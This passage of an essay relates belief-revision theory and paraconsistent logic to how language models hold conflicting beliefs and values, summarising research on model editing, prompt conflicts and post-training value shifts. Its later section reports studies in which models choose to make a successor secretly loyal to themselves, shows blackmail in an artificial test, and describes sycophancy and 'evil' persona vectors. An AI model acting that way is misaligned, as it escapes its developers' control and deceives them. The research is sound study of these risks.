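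Finally, the order in which information arrives matters. AGM's basic postulates put few constraints on repeated revision, so Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed further postulates in 1997. One is that if an agent learns p and then something that contradicts p, she should end up as if she had never learned p. Training a network does not enforce this rule. Each step starts from the parameters that earlier steps produced, so an early text can have a lasting effect even if later ones contradict it. Late texts may also have too much influence, which is one explanation Wen and colleagues considered for the swings they found between saved copies of Olmo 3.

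### Changing one fact and checking the consequences

Researchers can test how close training comes to revision by changing one of a model's beliefs and seeing what else changes. In model editing, they train the model a little further, often for no more than 20 to 40 steps, to give a new answer to a particular prompt. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that editing is an attempt at belief revision and inherits its problems. Someone who learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, for instance, can't tell from this alone whether both are American, both are Canadian or both come from a third country.

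Hase and colleagues built an artificial world from the database Wikidata to get a case with a definite right answer. Some facts in this world made others more likely. Where a person studied affected their probable occupation, and where they were born affected their probable citizenship. The researchers generated a corpus of 204 million tokens about this world, with some noise, and trained an 83-million-parameter network on it from scratch. The network memorised more than 90% of the 100,000 true facts.

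Hase and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model to the same corpus. It used the frequency of each fact and the rules of probability to calculate what an ideal agent should believe before and after learning something new. Unlike AGM, this standard includes degrees of belief. They then ran 5,000 test cases. In some of them, the edit should have changed the network's answer about a second, related fact. The table shows how often the network's answers matched the Bayesian model's in those cases.

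| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| The related fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% |
| The related fact about a different subject | 98% | 98% |

In one case, they changed Grace Stone Coates's place of study to San Salvador University. In the artificial world, this should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The network learned the new university but not the new occupation.

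The edits therefore met the success postulate and left other subjects alone, but the probabilities of related claims didn't change as they should have. This doesn't violate AGM, because someone who studied at San Salvador University could still be a Hollywood producer. The network did violate AGM by giving the edited sentence a high probability without doing the same for that sentence followed by "is true". However, it doesn't seem to have learned what "true", "and" or "not" meant even before the edits, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger network might do better.

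They also ask whose beliefs an edit changes. If a model simulates many authors, a sentence such as "the Space Needle is in London" doesn't indicate which author now believes it. An edit that works in one context may then fail in another because the model is simulating someone else. It may also fail because the editing method is poor, or because the model can't keep its beliefs consistent, and the three causes are hard to tell apart. For values, training an assistant to condemn the nurse's lie might not change its verdicts on similar lies.

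### Prompts that contradict what a model has learned

A prompt can contradict a model's knowledge without changing its parameters. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) mainly examines when a model follows the prompt in such cases. Jeripity Venkata asked five models 450 factual questions, mostly about creative works, each preceded by a false statement, such as the wrong director for a film.

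When the false statement appeared on its own, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models first gave their own answer and then saw the statement presented as a new source that disagreed, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Models also followed false statements less often when the fact was well known. In the second condition, Llama 4 Maverick followed them on 84.6% of the most obscure items and 53.8% of the most popular ones.

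This looks like entrenchment, with popular facts as the more entrenched beliefs. But Gärdenfors defined entrenchment by a belief's usefulness, whereas popularity, which Jeripity Venkata measured by Wikipedia page views, stands in for how often a fact occurs in the corpus. The instructions also had a very large effect. Models told to rely only on the document nearly always followed it, while models told to use their own knowledge still followed the document between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. That is a sensible response to two different requests, and it suggests that many answers in the first test reported what the document said rather than what the model had come to believe.

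Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, examined this difference in Qwen3, an 8-billion-parameter model. They put a false fact in a labelled part of the prompt and gave the model tasks that depended on it. When the model went along with the fact, it almost always mentioned that the fact came from the prompt. The researchers also estimated which words the model's internal activity pointed towards, and found words such as "false" and "wrong" far more often than when the prompt contained no fact. The model seems to have supposed the fact for the task without revising its beliefs.

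Further training partly closed the gap. Sutradhar and Roger trained the model on documents about ten thousand false facts, each document following a prompt that stated its fact. On simple questions about facts it had never seen in training, the model treated the prompt's fact as its own knowledge in 86% of answers, up from 9%. The internal signs of falsehood largely disappeared. But when a user pushed back, the model abandoned these facts more readily than models trained directly on a single false fact. A model can therefore adopt a claim in its answers, and to some extent internally, without holding it as firmly as what it learned from its corpus.

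### Whether values can be revised in the same way

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson and others have adapted AGM to preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they replace ordinary sentences with sentences of the form p ≥ q, meaning that p is at least as good as q, and treat a new preference as a revision by such a sentence. This requires some changes to the theory.

AGM can resolve circular preferences only if transitivity counts as one of the rules of its logic. Suppose the academic with three job offers prefers A to B and B to C, and then comes to prefer C to A. These preferences form a circle, but they do not contradict each other in ordinary logic, so under AGM he could keep all three. With transitivity added, he has to give up one of the first two, whichever is less entrenched.

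The success postulate is also harder to defend for values. If a reliable witness tells someone that the dying man saw through the story, she has a reason to believe that he did. If she learns that Author A approves of the lie, she has so far learned only what Author A thinks. She may find A's reasons convincing or reasonably reject them, so versions of belief revision that let an agent reject new information fit this case better.

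Moral philosophers have a less formal account of how such revision might work. John Rawls described a process in which a person compares her judgements about particular cases with her general principles and adjusts either one until they fit, a state he called reflective equilibrium. Neither the judgements nor the principles automatically have priority, so someone who thinks the nurse was wrong to lie, but also that kindness excuses a lie, could give up the verdict or qualify the principle.

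Reflective equilibrium can make one person's values coherent, but it won't necessarily make two people agree. Authors A and B are each consistent already. A accepts the principle that kindness excuses this lie and rejects the verdict that it is wrong, while B does the reverse. Each could go through the process and keep the same opinions. A model that represents both of them would have two equilibria and no reason yet to prefer one.

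This leads to an objection. Further observation can often show which of two conflicting factual beliefs should give way, so it could settle the dispute between A and C, but not the one between A and B. If observation can't show which of two values should give way, the choice between them looks arbitrary, even if we call it a revision.

Gärdenfors defines entrenchment by usefulness in inquiry or deliberation, so values can be more or less entrenched even without evidence for them. A person might care about honesty but judge that a particular lie was acceptable. If she stopped caring about honesty, she would also have to rethink what she believes about promises, testimony and friendship, whereas she could change her mind about the lie and leave nearly everything else in place. The rest of her values therefore give her a reason to revise her judgment of the lie first.

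I find the reply convincing as far as it goes.

Under the AGM theory of belief revision, an agent with settled priorities could revise her values rationally, but another agent with different priorities could just as rationally make the opposite revision. Almeida and Casals note that AGM offers little guidance on where these priorities, known as an entrenchment ordering, should come from.

For a language model, the ordering would have to come from the corpus or from its developers. If values behaved like the facts in Jeripity Venkata's test, the values repeated most in the corpus would become the most entrenched. The model could then keep a popular slogan about honesty while giving up the less frequently stated reasons why honesty matters.

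## Paraconsistent logic and divided minds

Belief revision removes a contradiction by giving up one of the beliefs that produce it. The alternative is to keep all of them and weaken the rules for drawing conclusions. Some weakening is necessary, because in classical logic anyone can get from a single contradiction to any sentence at all in three lines:

1. The lie is wrong, and the lie is not wrong.
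2. The lie is wrong, or Paris is in Germany. (This follows from the first half of line 1, since "A or B" is true whenever A is.)
3. Paris is in Germany. (This follows from line 2 and the second half of line 1.)

Logicians call this explosion. The pooled sentences about the nurse's lie explode too, because they imply both w and not-w. But a network trained on the three authors' documents won't start saying that Paris is in Germany, because it predicts text and doesn't work out everything its statements imply. Classical logic is therefore a poor guide to what else a network will assert once it has contradicted itself.

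A logic is paraconsistent if a contradiction does not imply every other statement in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) gives the example of Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, in which electrons orbit the nucleus without radiating energy, although the equations Bohr relied on imply that they must radiate. Physicists used the theory without inferring every possible claim about electrons from it. Reasoning this way does not require believing that some contradictions are true, which is a separate and more controversial view called dialetheism.

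### Sentences that are both true and false

In Graham Priest's logic LP, from 1979, a sentence can be true (t), false (f) or both (b). In 1977, Nuel Belnap had described a logic with a fourth value, neither (n). He meant it for a computer that takes information from several sources, which may contradict one another or leave a question open. These tables give the values of "A and B" and "A or B" in Belnap's logic, with A down the side and B along the top. Without the rows and columns for n, they are the tables for LP.

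| A and B | t | b | n | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **t** | t | b | n | f |
| **b** | b | b | f | f |
| **n** | n | f | n | f |
| **f** | f | f | f | f |

| A or B | t | b | n | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **t** | t | t | t | t |
| **b** | t | b | t | b |
| **n** | t | t | n | n |
| **f** | t | b | n | f |

"Not" swaps t and f and leaves b and n unchanged, and "if A then B" means "not-A or B". A sentence counts as at least true if its value is t or b. An argument is valid if its conclusion is at least true whenever all its premises are.

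Three assignments make all the pooled sentences at least true:

| m | w | If m then not w |
|---|---|---|
| b | t | b |
| t | b | b |
| b | b | b |

So one or both of the claims "the lie spares pain" and "the lie is wrong" may be both true and false. In each case, "Paris is in Germany" can still be simply false, so it doesn't follow.

However, LP and Belnap's logic also block some good arguments. In the top row, m and the conditional are at least true but not-w is false, so not-w does not follow from them. Author A uses this inference to conclude that the lie is not wrong, and A's opinions contain no contradiction. Adaptive logics, which Diderik Batens pioneered, block fewer of these arguments. They treat sentences as consistent until a contradiction turns up, then withdraw only the conclusions that depended on its absence. They would accept A's argument when applied to A's own documents,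 but withdraw its conclusion once someone pooled those documents with the others.

Another difficulty is that "A and B" is at least true whenever A and B are each at least true. The pooled sentences therefore imply their conjunction: the lie spares someone pain, it is wrong, and if it spares someone pain it is not wrong. None of the authors believes all three claims, and a network that matched the corpus perfectly would never write them together in one document.

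### Keeping the speakers apart

The Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski avoided this result in 1948 with the first formal paraconsistent logic. His discussive logic represents each participant by a possible world in which everything that participant believes is true. A sentence holds in the discussion if it is true in at least one of these worlds. Among our authors, w holds because B and C believe it, and not-w holds because A does. But "w and not-w" doesn't hold, because nobody believes it, so the logic doesn't let us join statements by different speakers with "and".

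The same restriction affects arguments with two premises. If only B and C had written documents, m would hold because of B and the conditional because of C, yet neither believes the conclusion that the lie is not wrong. Jaśkowski introduced a different conditional, "if some participant states that A, then B", for which the inference works. But Author C means that the lie would be excused if it spared the man pain, not if someone merely said it did.

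Discussive logic also requires each participant to be consistent. If one participant asserts "w and not-w" as a single claim, every statement follows, as in classical logic. The O-type authors in Andreas's encyclopedia, who believe every statement in two conflicting sets, could make such a claim, so discussive logic could not describe them.

Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed a method in 1970 that does not require knowing who said what. It takes a set of statements and finds its maximal consistent subsets, which are the consistent ones that would become inconsistent if anyone added another statement from the set. The pooled sentences have three:

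- m and w, which imply that the conditional is false (Author B's view).
- m and the conditional, which imply that the lie is not wrong (Author A's view).
- w and the conditional, which imply that the lie does not spare anyone pain (Author C's view).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which a conclusion follows if at least one of these subsets implies it. Both w and not-w then follow, but their conjunction does not. This matches the ideal network's documents. Some affirm m and w, others affirm not-w, and none affirms all three pooled sentences.

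A stricter version accepts only what every subset implies. For the three pairs, that is "m or w" and its consequences, so it establishes only that the lie spares someone pain or is wrong. The nurse gets no advice from this, because it rules out only the one view that none of the authors holds, namely that the lie neither spares anyone pain nor is wrong.

*A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge* (Roos, 2024), which reformulates a 1992 paper, extends the stricter version by letting some statements be more reliable than others. A reasoner starts with the most reliable statement and works down, keeping each one that is consistent with those already kept. If the ranking is incomplete, she tries every order compatible with it and accepts what every result implies. If w is the least reliable of the three sentences, she keeps m and the conditional and agrees with Author A. If she knows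 only that m is more reliable than w, she can end up with either m and w or m and the conditional. She can then conclude that the lie spares someone pain, but not whether it is wrong. She is in the same position when evidence has ruled out Author C's view but A and B still disagree.

Neither version records how many authors hold each opinion. A probabilistic method in *Bayes Meets Entailment and Prediction* (Kido and Okamoto, 2020) can recover the proportions in this example. It starts with every row of the truth table equally likely and treats each statement as a slightly unreliable report. As the chance of error shrinks towards zero, all the probability goes to the rows that make the most statements true. For the pooled sentences, these are the three authors' rows, which each make two sentences true, whereas the view nobody holds makes only one true. Each author's row gets a probability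 of one third, so m, w and the conditional each get two thirds, and "m or w" gets 1. The probability that Paris is in Germany does not change. The ideal network gives the same two thirds when someone asks it each question in a fresh context, although here the figure depends on the authors' views being equally common.

### Obligations that conflict

Logics of obligation have their own form of explosion. If the nurse ought to lie and ought not to lie, and obligations can always be combined, then she ought to both lie and not lie. In the standard logics, anyone who ought to bring about a contradiction ought to bring about everything it implies, so she also ought to steal the man's watch. Bas van Fraassen's "Values and the Heart's Command" (1973) blocks this while still allowing some obligations to be combined.

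Van Fraassen begins with the commands in force and asks which of them each possible outcome fulfils. Someone ought to do an act if some outcome that includes it fulfils a set of commands that no outcome without it fulfils. Author A only permits the nurse to lie, and a permission is not a command, so to apply this to her we have to imagine a stricter A who thinks kindness requires the lie. We also assume that only the lie would spare the man pain. She then ought to lie, because only lying fulfils the command to be kind, and ought not to lie, because only not lying fulfils the command to be honest. She has no obligation to do both, because no possible outcome includes both. She also has no obligation to steal the watch, since she can fulfil either command without stealing it.

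Compatible obligations do combine. If there is also a command to stay with the dying man, she ought to stay and lie, and she ought to stay and not lie. Smith, from Beirlaen's example, can still conclude that he ought to do alternative service.

We can also apply the method directly to the pooled sentences if we treat each one as a command to make that sentence true. Each author's view fulfils two commands that no other view fulfils together, so the method gives the same results as the looser version of Rescher and Manor's method. In *Moral dilemmas and nonmonotonic logic*, Horty says that van Fraassen only sketched his proposal, and develops it with nonmonotonic logic, in which adding a premise can cancel an earlier conclusion.

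Brink (1994), in *Moral conflict and its structure*, takes a position closer to the stricter version. Brink argues that when two obligations conflict and neither outweighs the other, the person's only obligation, all things considered, is to satisfy one or the other. The nurse would then do nothing wrong as long as she was either kind or honest. This removes the contradiction, but she still has to choose.

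### Beliefs in compartments

David Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), applied the idea of separate consistent sets to a single mind. He used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel, but he never believed all three at once. His beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments, and "different fragments came into action in different situations". One fragment contained the belief about the street, another contained the belief about the railway, and both contained the belief that they were parallel. When he noticed the conflict, he concluded that both ran roughly from north-east to south-west.

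Lewis thought that no sentence could literally be both true and false. But he was willing to call a sentence true *according to* a corpus, such as a textbook or someone's beliefs, if it was true according to one of the corpus's fragments. So a sentence and its negation can both be true according to a corpus while their conjunction is not. He objected that LP and Belnap's logic rule this out, because their truth tables make a conjunction true whenever both its parts are. He was inclined to think that classical logic holds in full within each fragment, and that people avoid trouble only by not reasoning from a mixture of fragments. *Compartmentalized Knowledge* describes the same restriction in his account of knowledge, where a person knows the conjunction of what she knows within a compartment but not across compartments.

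Lewis's three beliefs form three consistent pairs, but no fragment contained both the belief that the street ran east-west and the belief that the railway ran north-south. His fragments are therefore not simply the maximal consistent subsets of his beliefs. Which fragments a mind has depends on how it stores and uses information, so logic alone can't identify them. The same must be true of a model. A corpus may contain the opinions of A, B and C even if the network has learned only two of these well enough to reproduce them.

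He did find a use for three values in handling ambiguity, where a sentence can be true on one reading and false on another. If Author A calls an act wrong only when it deserves blame, and Author B calls it wrong whenever it breaks a duty, both might be right about the nurse. "The lie is wrong" would be b, and the authors would have no disagreement to resolve. Some contradictions in a real corpus are probably of this kind, though it is hard to believe that all the arguments about abortion or hunting are.

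More recent work uses fragments to explain why people can fail to use information they have. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, focuses on information that can guide a person's behaviour for some purposes but not others. The small network that recalled facts when answering questions, but often not when writing biographies, is a similar case. Its training texts agreed with one another, so fragments can arise even when the corpus is consistent.

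### Which fragment is active

Lewis gives no rule for when each fragment comes into action, so his account can explain almost any answer after the fact. For each disputed sentence, at least one of the three authors affirms it and at least one denies it, so some fragment fits whichever answer a network gives.

The ideal network from the first section does have a rule, which is to weight each author's view by how probable that view makes the text so far. So once a document contains answers to any two of the three questions, the third answer is certain. A network that mixed the authors' opinions at random would give the same proportion of "yes" answers in fresh contexts, but its first two answers in a document would not determine the third. The account can therefore be tested, provided someone states the fragments and the rule before seeing the answers.

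For a real model, the rule might depend on the apparent author of the text, the format, the task, or several of these together. The model that learned a false law of gravity used it to solve problems but rejected it when asked to criticise a text, which suggests that the task mattered. If a researcher has to add a new fragment for every new prompt, the account has failed, because it is no shorter than a list of the model's answers.

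The rule also determines whether a divided model has coherent values. One fragment might favour comforting lies and another telling patients the truth. If the comforting fragment is active only when a patient has no decisions left to make, together they behave like the pluralist who values both honesty and kindness. The values are then coherent by the criterion in the second section, because the rule depends on a morally relevant difference. They would not be coherent if the active fragment depended on whether the user writes formally. Egan lists the rational evaluation of fragmented believers among the problems that still need work.

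A second gap concerns what passes between fragments. Bryson Brown and Graham Priest address this with an approach they call "chunk and permeate". Each chunk of a theory is consistent and uses classical logic, and a further rule specifies which conclusions may pass from one chunk to another. They developed it for cases such as Bohr's atom and the early calculus, in which infinitesimals had to be both zero and not zero. In the case of the nurse's lie, the fact that the son has not phoned could pass among all three authors' chunks. But m could not pass from B's chunk to C's, because C denies m and C's chunk would then explode.

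Language models need something like this more than Lewis did, because a single prompt can contain statements by several authors. A user might paste in statements by A and C and ask for a recommendation. If the model treats both as its own premises, it reasons from a mixture of fragments, which Lewis thought people avoid. It can safely report the dispute by attributing each statement to its author, but knowing that A thinks the lie is kind and C thinks it causes more suffering does not settle what the nurse should do.

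### A reasoner that consults a language model

Belnap's imagined computer now has a working counterpart. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, extend a system they first published in 2025, in which a program reasons by paraconsistent rules and asks a language model about individual facts. For each fact, it uses two separate prompts. One asks whether the model can verify the statement and the other whether it can refute it. The possible results correspond to Belnap's values:

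| Can verify | Can refute | Value |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | true |
| no | yes | false |
| yes | yes | both |
| no | no | neither |

The program repeats each prompt several times, takes the majority answer and stores it, so that the value can't change in the middle of a proof. A further value covers failures to answer, which never occurred in the tests. Allen and colleagues prove that when a model supplies the facts, the logic can still derive every valid conclusion and no invalid ones. This guarantees that the reasoning is valid, but not that the model's answers are true.

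To test the answers, Allen and colleagues took 400 question-and-answer pairs from each of two factual benchmarks, GPQA and SimpleQA, half with right answers and half with wrong ones. They used six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer ones have since replaced. For comparison, they also simply asked each model whether the answer was true or false. They scored the results with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages performance on the true and the false answers. For the three larger models, using two prompts raised the score from 0.633 to 0.699 on GPQA and from 0.657 to 0.736 on SimpleQA. But the two-prompt method produced a definite verdict for fewer than 60% of the pairs, while the simple method produced one for all of them. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement comes from abstaining on uncertain cases.

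The larger models could both verify and refute about 30% of the answers, and could do neither for about 11%. Allen and colleagues interpret "both" as a contradiction in what the model has learned, but it may instead result from the prompts. A model may find support for a claim when asked to verify it, then find support for the opposite side when asked to refute it. In one comparison on SimpleQA, GPT models gave "both" for 59.0% of answers and Claude models for 19.6%. Their corpora differ, but so may their tendency to go along with a prompt. The rate was highest for questions about video games, at 63.6%, and lowest for history, at 35.7%, yet writers seem unlikely to disagree more about video games than about history. In the one example that involves a dispute over perspective, whether the discovery of America occurred in 1492, the model could neither verify nor refute the claim.

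Allen and colleagues also built a small database about medicines, with 28 general rules and 200 facts about individual drugs. Some of the rules were deliberately false, such as one stating that benzodiazepines are not addictive. The program derived 712 further statements and checked each with GPT-4o. The program found 92 contradictions, including one for each of the 25 opioids that the database classed as non-addictive. A classical reasoner could have derived any statement from these contradictions, whereas the paraconsistent one identified the disputed statements and went on using the rest. Because the contradictions were between the database and the model, the result shows how to contain errors in a database but provides little evidence about how a model contains its own contradictions.

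### Whether a logic explains anything, and how to act on it

One objection to all these logics is that they describe contradictory outputs without explaining them. If a model's verdict on the nurse has the value b, we know that the model has answered both ways, but not why or which answer it will give next. A defender can reply that the logics at least differ on which statements occur together. LP combines all three pooled sentences, which an ideal network never does in one document, so LP describes that network less well than the method of consistent subsets does.

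This reply is limited because a better description still isn't an explanation. Fragments come closer to one because researchers can look for them inside a network and change which one is active. When Andreas set his network's hidden state to its average on A-type articles, the network mostly wrote A-type text. But once researchers know which author the network has inferred and what it learned about that author, they can predict its answers without paraconsistent logic. I think the objection succeeds against LP and Belnap's logic as theories of how models work, though both remain useful for building programs that reason from models' output.

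It is also unclear how an agent can act on two answers. The nurse either tells the man that his son phoned or doesn't, and an assistant that advises her can't recommend both. The agent could choose an act that every fragment accepts. Author A only permits the lie, so all three authors would accept a nurse who doesn't tell it. But this policy always favours whoever forbids the most, and it fails if we replace A with the stricter version, who thinks kindness requires the lie. Brink's view would then allow the nurse to pick either act, and an observer couldn't predict which.

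An assistant can also decline to judge. Allen and colleagues compare their system to a medical program that refers ambiguous cases to a doctor, which is better than confidently misdiagnosing them. This works when someone else can decide in time. But if the dying man asks the assistant whether his son has phoned, refusing to answer is also an act, and he may well guess the reason.

Lewis's account has the most direct reply, since only one fragment is active at a time and it gives one answer. Lewis could walk down Nassau Street without consulting his beliefs about the railway. But the account has difficulty with a series of acts. An assistant might keep a patient's secret on Monday under one fragment and reveal it on Tuesday under another, and each act would make sense by itself. To prevent this, the assistant would need a priority between secrecy and disclosure that holds whichever fragment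 is active.

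## How post-training selects, amplifies or unifies values

Developers could try to give an assistant such a priority in post-training. The fourth premise of the case for "no" is that post-training leaves a model without coherent values of its own, which implies that they would fail. One way to test this premise is to post-train base models on opinions that conflict in known proportions and measure which opinions the models then express.

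### Eleven mixtures of opinion

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, started from survey questions that two groups of Americans usually answer differently. They had 200 questions for Democrats and Republicans, 156 for groups that differ in education, and 104 for groups that differ in religion. For each pair of groups, they set some questions aside for testing and wrote 25 paraphrases of each remaining question. They then built eleven corpora. In the party corpora, the share of examples that gave the Democrats' usual answer rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, and the rest gave the Republicans' answer.

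They trained three base models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using three common methods:

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains a model to reproduce example answers, with the same penalty as in pretraining.
- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** uses pairs of answers and makes the chosen one more probable relative to the rejected one.
- **Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO)** has the model produce several answers to a question and reinforces those that earn more reward than the others.

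Every model first went through SFT, which taught it to reply with the number of an option. Some then went through DPO, GRPO or both, in either order.

Suppose a model gives the Democrats' usual answer to n₁ questions and the Republicans' to n₂. Its agreement score is

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

so 0.5 means that it agrees with both equally often. The amplification score measures how much further the model leans than its corpus did. If p is the share of Democratic answers in the corpus, then

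amplification = agreement − p, when p is above 0.5

amplification = p − agreement, when p is below 0.5

For example, if 70% of the answers in a training corpus are Democratic, and the trained model agrees with Democrats on 90 questions and Republicans on 10, its agreement score is 0.9 and its amplification score is 0.2.

When the models answered directly, they exaggerated the majority in their corpus on the questions that the corpus covered. Some exaggeration is expected, because a network that matches the proportions on every question will still give the majority answer every time if it always picks the most probable one, as in the majority calculation for the three authors. But the exaggeration remained when Liu and colleagues counted the probabilities of all the options. This is harder to explain, at least for SFT, because the SFT penalty is smallest when the probabilities match the proportions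 in the examples.

Amplification was strongest after SFT alone and on paths that ended in DPO, and weakest when GRPO came last. It persisted when the researchers mixed in ordinary tasks or started from models that had already been post-trained.

When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their agreement scores stayed close to the proportions in the corpus. Reasoning made them reproduce the corpus's divisions more faithfully, which is evidence against the idea that a model will reason its way to one side of a dispute. However, these were small models, and they learned from reasoning that GPT-5.4 had written.

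The preferences also spread to questions the researchers had set aside. Agreement on these questions rose as the share of Democratic answers increased from 30% to 70%, then levelled off. The overall shift was smaller than on the questions in the corpus. The models had therefore learned something more general than a list of answers, perhaps what kind of person would give them.

A preference that spreads makes a model more predictable but not necessarily coherent. A score of 0.7 could come from a model that always takes the Democrats' side on the same 70% of questions, or from one that changes sides when the wording changes. Even a score of 1 only means that the model gives one group's most common answer every time, and those answers can contradict one another, as the three authors' do.

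### Undoing an earlier preference

Post-training may be able to remove a model's preferences as well as create them. Liu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on eleven data mixtures to make eleven versions of Llama 3.1, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%. They then trained each version further on all eleven mixtures.

A second round of SFT largely erased the earlier preference. All eleven versions agreed equally with both parties when Democratic answers made up between 40% and 60% of the new corpus. DPO preserved much more of the earlier preference. A balanced corpus left the models close to where they had started, and an extreme preference disappeared only if the new corpus clearly favoured the other party. GRPO was about as effective as DPO at restoring balance, except in the most extreme case. On paths that included GRPO, no mixture restored the balance from some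 starting points. This fits the way GRPO works, because there is no better answer to reinforce if every answer the model produces favours the same party. Paths that combined DPO and GRPO were the least effective.

An earlier preference could also affect later training after it had stopped showing in a model's answers. In one test, the researchers trained models a little further on Republican answers. Among models that had gone through three stages, those that had favoured Democrats from the start changed 28% of their Democratic answers, while those that had favoured Republicans after the first stage and Democrats only later changed 83%. So two models can give much the same answers to a survey and still differ in how easily further training reverses them. The belief sets in AGM likewise don't record what an agent would give up first.

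Prompts, by contrast, seem to have swayed models less if they had a clear preference early on, even when later training had reversed it. When Liu and colleagues told models to ignore earlier instructions and choose the other party's answer, models that had gone from neutral to Democratic in two stages switched on 39% of the relevant questions. Models that had been Democratic throughout switched on 14%, and models that had started out Republican switched on only 2%.

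### Which stage fixes a model's values

Liu and colleagues deliberately included opposed opinions in their corpora, but most post-training data do not contain them. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) instead trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on popular public datasets. At regular intervals during training, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics (for example, "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?") and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

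SFT changed the answers quickly. One of the two datasets, WildChat, consists of real conversations with an earlier assistant, and 72.3% of its relevant replies are neutral. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, with nearly all of the change in the first tenth of training. The other dataset, Alpaca, consists of machine-written tasks, and 67% of its relevant replies are supportive. Training on Alpaca made the same model more supportive of immigration. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions rather than to hold particular views on immigration.

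Probably not all of these changes were changes in values. WildChat's neutrality probably comes from the older assistant's cautious style. Models trained on Alpaca became more supportive on every topic the researchers studied, so they may just have become more agreeable.

Bhatia and colleagues found that later training on two standard datasets of paired replies mostly preserved the stances that SFT had produced, because the better and worse replies in each pair tend to take the same side and differ in style. They call the changes minimal, which seems to understate the effect on some topics. On climate change, training with SimPO raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.27.

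To find out whether the methods or the data were responsible, they generated 9,453 pairs of replies that took opposite sides. DPO strengthened the stance that the pairs favoured if the model already leaned that way, but moved the model only part of the way towards that stance if it leaned the other way. PPO, an older method that penalises the model for departing from its earlier behaviour, changed the probability of a supportive answer on immigration by at most 0.02. Both studies therefore found that DPO tends to preserve what SFT has taught.

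Research on a commercial model gives this some support. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports that pretraining and SFT together seem to cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties, though the team does not extend the claim to other model families. However, a Google DeepMind follow-up found that deleting the SFT examples that display an unwanted trait, the obvious way to remove it, often works surprisingly poorly. The traits the team examined included negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in an artificial test.

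The Llama experiments suggest one possible reason. Liu and colleagues had their opinionated models answer 5,000 questions from each of three sets, including school mathematics problems, and trained smaller models on the answers. None of the questions asked for an opinion about a social issue, but the smaller models acquired their teachers' preferences, including on survey questions that were not in the teachers' training data. If text that expresses no opinion can pass on a preference, deleting the examples that express it may not be enough.

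### What pretraining leaves behind

Experiments that vary the pretraining corpus suggest that pretraining still matters even when developers choose the right SFT examples. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on ordinary web text and on three altered versions of it. One version left out most discussion of AI. The other two each added generated documents, about 1% of the total, about AIs in difficult situations. The AIs behaved well in one version and badly in the other.

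The researchers told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it choices between two actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to the model's own. The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action, which goes against what the developers want, 45% of the time. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs to the training text cut this to 9%, while leaving out discussion of AI cut it only to 31%. On questions the added documents weren't written to cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Documents about badly behaved AIs raised the rate from 45% to 51% on the scenarios they described and did not change it on the others.

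All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, against 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs. This is good evidence for part of the fourth premise, because identical post-training didn't make the models alike. But the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make that conduct easier for later training to target.

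If training reproduces opinions in proportion to their share of the text, the relevant share is probably that of texts about AIs facing this kind of choice. The added documents were only 1% of the corpus, but they may well have outnumbered all the other texts of that kind, which would explain their large influence. If so, developers can change an assistant's conduct without settling the corpus's disagreements about anything else.

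Researchers can also look for the traits inside a network. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, studied evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor in Olmo 3. For each trait, they had the model write text that displayed it and text that displayed its opposite. They averaged the network's internal activity over each kind of text, then subtracted the opposite's average from the trait's. The result is a persona vector, and adding it to the network's activity while the model writes strengthens the trait.

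Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining forms a model's personas and post-training adjusts how strongly they show. They found usable vectors for character traits after 0.22% of pretraining, though the humour vector was still weak at the end. Vectors from those early checkpoints also worked on the finished assistant, even though they pointed in a rather different direction from the later ones. Of the post-training stages, DPO weakened the evil and sycophantic traits most.

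This is evidence that post-training leaves the network able to produce other characters. It does not show that the Assistant has their values, because the researchers had to alter the network's activity to bring the traits out. Similarly, if a drug made a kind person cruel, that would not prove she was cruel before. For coherence, it matters more whether ordinary requests can also bring these traits out.

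### One voice throughout the corpus

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) argues that post-training assembles an ordinary assistant from fragments of many speakers' personas, so the assistant's values depend on what those fragments happened to contain. This argument draws partly on the persona selection model. As a remedy, the paper proposes putting the desired persona into the corpus from the beginning.

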